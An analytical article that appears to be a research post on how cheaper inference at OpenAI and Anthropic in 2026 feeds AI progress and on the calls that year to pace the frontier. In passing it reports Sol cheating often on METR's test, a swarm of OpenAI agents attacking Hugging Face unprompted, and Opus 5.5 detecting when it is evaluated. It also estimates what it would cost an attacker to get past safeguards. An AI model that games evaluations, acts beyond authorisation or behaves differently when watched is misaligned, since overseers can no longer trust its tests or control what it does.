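"Making itself cheaper" means that the same model costs less to run, since Sol didn't change its own parameters in any of this work. OpenAI described the process as "human-led". Sol came closer to building a model in another project. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a loosely worded prompt, and Sol found the settings, chose the chips and ran Luna's post-training, the training stage that follows basic text prediction. Jason Liu, an OpenAI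 employee, later clarified that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol had adapted it for Luna, which Liu thought would have taken two researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

### From engineering to prices

On 30 July, the day after the engineering post, OpenAI announced that it was passing the gains on to customers.

| Model | Input and output price per million tokens, 9 July | From 30 July | Cut |
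|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | $5 and $30 | unchanged | none |
| Terra | $2.50 and $15 | $2 and $12 | 20% |
| Luna | $1 and $6 | $0.20 and $1.20 | 80% |

Sol's customers got the fast mode instead of a lower price.

The published engineering gains are too small to explain Luna's price. A 20% fall in serving cost gives 25% more output per dollar, and a further 15% gain raises that to 44% if the two gains don't overlap. Even then, the cost per token falls by only about 30%. Keeping the same profit margin after an 80% price cut requires a fivefold gain in output per dollar. Load balancing may account for some of the difference. OpenAI may also have set Luna's first price well above cost, or accepted a lower margin.

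Competition was probably another reason for the price cuts. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that they came three weeks after launch, though such cuts often take months, and that cheaper Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. The title of The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* also links the cuts to Chinese pricing.

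OpenAI described the cuts as "advancing the price-performance frontier", and the evidence supports this. OpenAI reports that on BrowseComp, a test of searching the web for obscure facts, GPT‑5.5 scored 84.36% for $33.27, while Luna at launch scored 84.04% for $1.33. The July cut would lower Luna's cost to about 27 cents. The cuts could affect the capability frontier only through later models.

### More practice in reinforcement learning

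Cheap inference contributes most directly to a stronger model through reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from. *SortedRL* (2026) puts generation at up to 70% of the computing when answers can run to 16,000 tokens. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods, found that this share rises as answers get longer.

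*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) breaks down the time spent training two models for Cantonese. In the long second stage of reinforcement learning, generation took 81% of the time in a typical step for one model and 87% for the other. In the first stage, which used much less compute, it took only 37% and 23%. Reinforcement learning used 1,697 chip-hours in total, compared with 327 for the project's other training. The 327 chip-hours exclude the original training of the existing models that the researchers started from. Leading companies don't publish such breakdowns, and theirs may differ.

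Suppose a developer has $1 million for reinforcement learning. Each attempt costs 8 cents to generate and 2 cents to check and learn from, so the money buys 10 million attempts, or 16 at each of 625,000 problems. The model solves some of these problems in only 1% of attempts, so 16 attempts often produce no success to learn from. The table shows what happens if generation gets cheaper and the developer spends the savings on more attempts at the same problems.

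| Fall in generation cost | Total attempts | Attempts per problem | Chance of at least one success on a hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.0 million | 16 | 15% |
| 20% (the kernel gain) | 11.9 million | 19 | 17% |
| 30% (both published gains) | 13.2 million | 21 | 19% |
| 80% (if Luna's whole cut reflected lower costs) | 27.8 million | 44 | 36% |

An 80% fall in the cost of generating attempts allows only 2.8 times as many on the same budget, because the cost of learning from each attempt stays the same. Even free generation would allow only five times as many. If generation were 37% of the cost to begin with, as in the first stage of one Cantonese model, the 80% fall would allow just 1.4 times as many.

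Each additional attempt also tends to help less than the one before. If a model's score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in attempts, the two published gains together add about 1.2 points, and the 80% fall adds 4.4. That is a useful improvement for no extra money, but a developer could gain more by doubling its budget than from all the savings that OpenAI quantified.

The capability frontier advances if the model learns something from its rare successes that lets it solve problems it previously never solved. Those problems can then become training material. If what it learns doesn't help with such problems, training only makes the model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Extra attempts also need a dependable checker, or the model will learn from wrong answers that pass.

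Only some of the techniques that make a model cheaper to serve also make it cheaper to train. Faster kernels probably do, since serving and training involve much the same arithmetic. A draft model is less useful in training, because it learns to predict a finished model's output and the model being trained keeps changing. Speed can matter more than cost in training. The larger Cantonese model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit, and waiting for those took up most of the time.

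### Synthetic data and longer reasoning

Cheaper inference also lets a developer generate more synthetic data, such as worked solutions, for a later model to imitate. DeepSeek did this with R1, but the examples cost only about $10,000 to create, so an 80% reduction would have saved just $8,000. Cost was hardly the constraint for data of that kind. It matters more when the examples are long agent sessions or the developer discards most of what the model writes.

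In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider data a possible bottleneck for AI progress. They cite researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most improvements in AI methods are really improvements in data. In their view, filtering the text used in initial training seems to give a one-time boost, but AI systems might keep producing new material for later stages, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. They found almost no estimates of what companies spend on data, so outsiders can't tell how much companies would save by generating it more cheaply.

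The evidence on whether Sol can do this work well is mixed. OpenAI's system card for GPT‑5.6 describes a test that gives an agent five hours and one chip to improve a small open model. Sol and Terra were better than GPT‑5.5 at selecting training data and running experiments, but OpenAI found that they often fell back on a narrow set of strategies. At higher effort, models sometimes tuned the small model too closely to the test, which made the result worse.

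Longer reasoning is the quickest way to get better answers, since it needs no new training. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), introduced an "ultra" setting that runs four agents in parallel by default. The setting raised Sol's score from 88.8% to 91.9% on a test of command-line work and from 71.2% to 74.3% on one that involves finding software vulnerabilities. Cheaper tokens let more customers afford such settings. Wider access doesn't advance the capability frontier by itself, but it could contribute indirectly if the developer uses the better answers in research or as training data.

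The gains here were about three points and could have taken four times the tokens. A developer with a fixed amount of computing might get more from running four separate jobs.

### More automated research

A developer can also use cheaper inference for agents that write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. OpenAI said in the launch post that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, and it may still have been small in July. OpenAI acknowledged that figures like this measure adoption rather than research progress.

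OpenAI's tests suggest that research assistance is getting much cheaper. On its index of AI research tasks, Luna scored 41.9% and GPT‑5.5 41.7%. GPT‑5.5 cost twice as much per token as Terra did at launch, so after the July price cut Luna matched GPT‑5.5's score at about a twenty-fifth of the token price. A company that had rationed GPT‑5.5 agents could now run many more agents at the same level, if its internal costs fell roughly as much.

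More agents help only with the parts of research that agents can do. Sol fixed or explained 68.3% of 41 problems from real OpenAI experiments, up from 50% for GPT‑5.5. The remaining problems could still take an experienced researcher hours or days. In another test, agents had to reduce the training time of a small language model. Sol cut it by 9.7% and the cheaper Terra cut it by 14.5%, while the best human solution cut it by 72.4%.

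METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, ran a harder version of that exercise by giving six models a training program that people had already improved many times. Each model could spend up to $10,000, but their contributions were small, The Decoder reported. In an estimate it called very uncertain, METR said human improvements had cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. At that rate, $10,000 might have bought about 4% from people.

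*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that can help pick only the low apples. On this view, cheaper inference pays for more robots of the same height, which clear the low branches sooner. After that, the developer needs a taller robot or human pickers. Kernel improvements run out in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a kernel already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency, further work can at most double its efficiency.

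### Revenue, margins and chips

Finally, customers' payments can buy computing power for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens at individual AI companies. They estimate that revenue is growing around threefold a year, but add that investors still fund most of the companies' spending. Low prices could then indirectly help fund the next model, if investors take rapid growth in use as a sign of future profit.

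A price cut can also work against this route. Suppose Luna's output cost OpenAI $1 per million tokens to produce when the price was $6, for a profit of $5. If production costs fall by 30% and the price falls to $1.20, the profit is 50 cents. OpenAI would have to sell ten times as many tokens to make the same profit, which would take seven times as many chips. OpenAI doesn't publish its production costs, so the real figures could be better or worse.

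OpenAI said in its engineering post that demand was growing faster than capacity, which suggests that customers would quickly use up much of the computing power saved by efficiency gains. In early 2023, ChatGPT's traffic took computing power away from training.

OpenAI cut prices again within two months, when it released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September. They were better than the GPT‑5.6 versions and cost half as much or less. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the company credited improvements to inference and caching with letting it lower prices and raise capability together. The release shows that OpenAI could do both at once, but not that the July savings paid for the better models.

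### Whether the feedback sustains itself

OpenAI claimed in its July price announcement that as its models improve, "our ability to improve efficiencies accelerates". Anthropic has made similar claims about AI development as a whole. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's figure that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before Claude Code. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI that can fully build its own successor as a prospect the company has not achieved.

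Neither claim settles how strong the feedback is. A company can write most of its code with AI and still have to wait for experiments, and a model can make itself cheaper once without making the next saving any easier. Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if people, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. In their model, that requires

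r × u × c > 1.

Here r is the percentage improvement in AI methods from 1% more research effort, and u is the proportional increase in research effort for each point models gain on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The term c is the number of points models gain when methods become about 2.7 times as efficient (one unit on a natural log scale).

They set r at 1, because methods and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and used past models to estimate c at 6.5. The threshold for u is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15%. When u is 15%, one extra point raises research effort by 15%, which improves methods by about 15% and so produces roughly one more point.

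To estimate the current value of u, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when there was no clear evidence of any productivity gain. The sixteenth root of four is 1.09, so each point raised productivity by about 9%, which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but 9% is an average over the period, and they believe the effect of each point is growing.

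Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress. Multiplying 9% by 6.5 gives just under 0.6, so each point of progress leads to that much of another point, which in turn leads to about a third of a point, and so on. If that ratio held, progress would eventually run at more than twice the rate it would have without the feedback, though it would still depend on more chips and researchers. If staff were really only twice as productive, the speed-up would be about 1.4 times.

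The paper's second method supports a more sceptical answer and is more directly relevant to cheap inference. It estimates u by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to inference by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3, which represents the value of better models relative to more copies of existing ones. Even with the higher factor, inference would have to be about half of all research spending for u to reach the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the factor comes from older studies that don't match well.

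The same figures give a rough estimate of the effect of OpenAI's published savings. If inference makes up 10% of research spending, getting 44% more inference for the same money raises total research effort by just under 4%, which would eventually add about a quarter of a point on the index. Getting five times as much would add about one point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. These estimates cover only automated research and leave out reinforcement learning and revenue.

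According to OpenAI's summary in the system card, METR also judged in mid-2026 that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. Sol cheated so often on METR's usual test that METR did not consider the result reliable, so it based its judgment on other evidence, including incident reports from OpenAI.

In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers behind the paper called their calculation "very loose" and a first draft, and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. One of the biggest gaps in the data is the share of research spending that goes to inference. OpenAI has published how fast the corresponding share of its research computing grew, but not how large it is.

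## Cheaper models released during the 2026 calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, six weeks after OpenAI's July price cuts, Anthropic CEO Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI progress. OpenAI CEO Altman said the same day that he agreed. Ten days later, their companies released cheaper models within hours of each other. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

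At the end of September, OpenAI shelved its next flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. But it released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. New flagships followed in November: Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th and GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, with GPT-6.2 Sol alongside it. Amodei disclosed in a second essay, published on 30 November, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model.

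### Prices and costs per task

| Model | Release in 2026 | Input and output price per million tokens | Price of the model before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | $4 and $20 | $5 and $25 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | $2 and $10 | $4 and $20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | $0.10 and $0.50 | $0.20 and $1.20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | end of September | $2 and $10 | $2 and $10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | $8 and $40 | $10 and $50 |
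| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | $8 and $40 | $10 and $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | $2 and $10 | $2 and $10 |

OpenAI told Franzen that the September prices for Sol and Luna were permanent. Sol's price fell further than the table shows, because OpenAI had already cut the price of GPT‑5.6 Sol after its July launch. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon, its strongest reasoning model, at $2 and $10 but planned to double both prices on 1 December, according to TecAdmin (2026).

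Anthropic claimed that Opus 5.5 cost 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. According to *Claude Opus 5.5* (Vonk, 2026), the company attributed the saving to lower prices per token and to the model using fewer tokens. Most prices fell by 20%, but the price of cache reads (input the model has already processed) fell by 60%. If cache reads made up half of the old bill, the same tokens would now cost 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 60% of what they did, so the price cuts alone would account for the whole 40% saving.

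Anthropic says that cache reads make up most of the cost of agentic and coding work, so the advertised saving on that work doesn't require the model to use fewer tokens. There is some evidence that Opus 5.5 does use fewer, though. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes an early test in which Opus 5.5 audited and fixed a 200,000-line codebase in under three hours, while Opus 5 took more than 20 hours and used 2.5 times as many tokens. If the mix of tokens was the same, the cost would have fallen by at least 68%, but this is a single job from a tester working with Anthropic.

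### What the calls would slow

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to.

He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. He proposed three steps:

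- Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Neither the definition nor the three steps limit what a company may charge or how fast its models may run. A developer could halve its prices and still comply, provided it had safeguarded the model. Amodei did back measures against unauthorized distillation, one source of cheap models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He supported these measures, along with chip controls, so that a slowdown would not let China overtake the United States.

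Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) criticized the plan for a different omission. The only step Anthropic took on its own lets others check what it does but doesn't slow it down. A slowdown depends on others, because competitors would need an antitrust exemption from the US government before they could even discuss limits.

A public letter called "Pacing the Frontier" asked governments to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI that develops AI, which is narrower than AI progress in general. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which quotes the letter, uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers in a country or worldwide build AIs "above a specified capability level".

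This definition is the easiest to apply to cheap models, because a model counts only if it is above the chosen level, whatever it costs. But efficiency makes such a limit harder to enforce. Suppose reaching the level takes a $1 billion training run today, and the cost falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed in 2025. Two years later, it would take about $63 million, and regulators would have many more companies to watch.

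Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Elon Musk also supported Amodei. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Under that approach, the capability frontier would keep moving inside the companies while customers got cheaper access to products already on sale.

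### How Anthropic defended Opus 5.5

Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), describes the model as "our first release since we called for pacing the frontier" and lists precautions. METR and another outside group, Frontier Design, had tested the model. It had done better than any earlier model on Anthropic's automated behaviour audit, which covers thousands of simulated situations, and it came with the safeguards developed for the company's most capable models.

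Dianne Penn, who manages research products at Anthropic, later gave CNBC a shorter version of this defence: "We called for pacing, not pausing." The quotation appears in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the company.

Anthropic called Opus 5.5 "the new leading model" rather than arguing that a cheaper model in its second tier didn't affect the frontier. It defended the release by saying it had taken care, which is consistent with what Amodei had asked for but is much weaker evidence that Anthropic had slowed down. A company can't train and test a model in ten days, so Opus 5.5 was almost certainly well into development when the essay appeared, and nobody outside the company knows when Anthropic would otherwise have released it.

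Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance* reports that Anthropic acknowledged Opus 5.5 often seems to detect when someone is evaluating it, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict from tests.

### Whether the September models were at the frontier

In the Fortune article *What AI slowdown?*, Nolan (2026) described the releases of 22 September as "not frontier models", meaning that they were not a major step up in capabilities. This is true of GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which were weaker than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since 3 September.

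It is harder to defend for Opus 5.5. That month the model took first place on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index with a score of 58. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had shared the lead two weeks earlier with 53. On GDPval-AA, a test of work from 44 occupations, Opus 5.5 scored 1,846 and Fable 5.1 scored 1,735. Anthropic also reported that Opus 5.5 converted a large program from one programming language to another in 9.5 hours, compared with 12 hours for Fable 5.1.

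Opus 5.5 was the best model on general sale by at least one broad measure, and it cost 60% less per token than Fable 5.1. Nolan's description is accurate only if "major" is read strictly. A five-point gain over the previous leaders may not be a major step, but a model doesn't need a large lead to be at the frontier.

It is unknown whether Opus 5.5 advanced the capability frontier in the strict sense, because that frontier includes unreleased models. Freedom Bunker repeats a claim by unnamed insiders that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more capable than anything they sell. If that is true, Opus 5.5 brought the public closer to the frontier but did not advance it.

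The model was also weaker in some subjects than its general scores suggest. When its safeguards blocked a task during testing, an older model took over. According to Anthropic, this was Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology and the development of advanced language models. The company says the substitution probably lowered the scores. A customer who bought Opus 5.5 in September therefore got the leading model for office work but, for a blocked security task, one at least two releases older.

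### How soon cheaper models caught up

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, at a fifth of Astra's original token price. ARC Prize has independently tested both on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games without instructions. The figures for the newer models come from thezvi.

| Model | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
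| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | $5,500 | 98.2% | $1,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | $24,200 | 100.0% | $4,100 |

With the Provider Adapter, Sol came within half a point of Astra's maximum-effort score for about 9% of the cost. With the Standard harness, it matched Astra's high-effort score for about 13% of the cost but remained eight points below Astra's best. So whether the cheap model had caught up in November depends on the harness, and a harder test might show a difference between models that both score near 100%.

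Part of the saving comes from Sol's lower prices. Its fresh input and output cost a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra's, and its cached input costs a tenth as much. If both models used the same tokens, Sol's bill would be 10% to 20% of Astra's. Lower prices alone could therefore explain the 13% figure, but the 9% figure implies that Sol also used fewer tokens.

Cheap models score close behind expensive ones on other measures, though most of these results come from the companies selling the models. OpenAI claims that Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, at about a fifth of the cost. Google reports that Gemini 4 Neon, priced at $3 and $15, scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, each priced at $8 and $40, scored about 62 and 65 on the same index, according to Inc. Russia.

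User reactions were mixed. One user quoted by thezvi gives every problem to Sol first and asks Astra only when Sol fails. With the 6.2 models, that user found that Sol now handled most of the work. Another user called Sol "trash" and preferred Astra.

If cheap models lag flagships by around 11 weeks, a freeze on new flagships stops the public from getting abilities beyond those of existing flagships, but does little to keep the existing abilities expensive. If every company had frozen its flagships for six months on 3 September, cheap models could have reached roughly the same level by late November and kept falling in price for another three months.

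The best public models kept improving in the autumn of 2026, so the period is a poor test of what cheaper models do when the frontier is fixed. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by almost eight points with the Standard harness. OpenAI reports that it also scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost per task. Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 on almost every ability Anthropic tested.

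### Safeguards on cheaper models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two levels of concern, High and Critical. OpenAI first rated a model Critical for cybersecurity in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra, and gave both GPT-6.2 models, including Sol, the same rating in November. The rating is based on a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, not on harm it has done. Astra was also the first public OpenAI model rated High for helping to improve AI.

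Within 11 weeks, an ability that OpenAI places in its most serious category thus moved from a model whose output cost $50 per million tokens to one whose output costs $10. OpenAI released both November models with tighter safeguards, which it says also block some legitimate security research.

Anthropic had faced the same question with Opus 5.5. It had launched Opus 5 in July with fairly relaxed restrictions because it judged that model less able to exploit vulnerabilities. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* reports that the company found Opus 5.5 comparable to Mythos 5.1 in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic sells Mythos only to organizations it has vetted, and sells Fable, which has stricter safeguards, to the general public. At least in version 5.2, the two share the same underlying model. Anthropic therefore gave Opus 5.5 the safeguards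 of Fable 5.1, although Opus 5.5 was in a cheaper tier.

Those safeguards restrict requests for help with tasks such as finding exploits in compiled software or developing biological weapons. Qualified security professionals and biologists can apply for wider access. Another measure, preserved thinking, stops API customers from editing Claude's earlier context. Anthropic says this makes large-scale distillation harder. The measure covers only accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, so a company with older accounts could avoid it.

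Both companies thus based safeguards on what a model can do, regardless of its price tier. That is sensible as a minimum, but a lower price can increase the harm from the same ability. For example, an attacker who has got past the safeguards might want to search 10,000 programs for flaws, using a million output tokens on each. The output would cost $500,000 at GPT-6 Astra's launch price and $100,000 at GPT-6.2 Sol's price. Some criminal groups that couldn't afford $500,000 might be able to afford $100,000.

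Price matters much less for getting past the safeguards. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded and each took 5,000 output tokens, the expected cost would be $250 with Fable 5.1 and $100 with Opus 5.5. A serious attacker could easily afford either. The greater risk for the attacker is that the company would notice the 999 failed attempts and close the account.

Defenders can also search their own programs more cheaply, and they have no reason to evade anyone. But they benefit only if the safeguards allow their requests. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. If it doesn't also allow more requests from attackers, that change helped defenders more than a 20% price cut could.

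### Benefits below a ceiling, or fuel for the race

Supporters of cheap models can appeal to Amodei's own aim of keeping AI's benefits, such as faster medical research, while giving safety work time to catch up. A hospital that starts using last summer's best model at a fifth of the price benefits without anyone having to build a more dangerous one. If Anthropic and OpenAI kept prices high, some customers would also move to models without any monitoring. Freedom Bunker reports that Chinese open-weight models are up to 30 times cheaper than American ones and that American companies have come to depend on them.

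This argument works only if the capability ceiling doesn't rise. It rose in November, and American companies are not the only ones that can raise it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, two months after GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.6 points below Astra on the Respan Index.

Opponents object that cheap models fund the next expensive ones. Freedom Bunker cites Anthropic's share-sale prospectus, which describes a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases as essential to staying at the frontier. By that account, a release like Opus 5.5 helps the company keep up with its competitors.

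It is less clear how much money the cheap models bring in. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan that the price war was reducing the companies' ability to profit from AI. He said businesses were moving to cheaper models, and the companies were also cutting the prices of their most expensive ones. OpenAI's November price cut fits his account, since it lowered Astra to exactly the price Anthropic had set for Fable 5.2 eight days earlier.

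Investors can replace profits lost in a price war, which could otherwise slow the race by leaving AI companies less to reinvest. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to Freedom Bunker, about seven times its second-quarter revenue. That makes a lower profit margin on Opus 5.5 unlikely to delay the company's next training run.

Amodei (2026) conceded part of the critics' case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He described a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company pulls its rivals towards better safety practices. This strategy works best for the leading company, he wrote, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* replies that the strategy leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. Its author, thezvi, doubted that the trade was a good one, since Amodei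 also says that a company can influence its rivals without leading.

### The November restrictions

The second essay goes further than the first in the steps Anthropic takes on its own. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it may use that model for safety work but not for research on making future models more capable.

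Amodei wants Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier company, along with risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He compared the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away.

The hold on frontier releases comes closest to a policy of cheap models below a ceiling, because it leaves Anthropic free to keep selling its released models and cutting their prices. Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, saw this as the flaw. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 both went on sale after the first essay, while Anthropic delayed a training run that nobody outside the company can see. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic delayed something, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but points out that the company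 is the only source for both the original date and the new one.

Embedded evaluators could check the dates, but thezvi reports that companies wanting to protect their intellectual property have not given them full employee access.

The proposed legal wait could meaningfully limit the use of new models in capabilities research. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 within 48 days of each other. If models that advance the frontier finished training at that interval, a 60-day wait would mean each had a successor before its developer could use it for capabilities research. With a 14-day wait, the developer could use each model for 34 days before the next one finished training.

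Even the longer wait restricts only which model a company can use for research. Cheaper inference would let the company run many more copies of an older model in the meantime on the same budget. More copies can't fully replace a better model, but they could make up part of the time lost to waiting.
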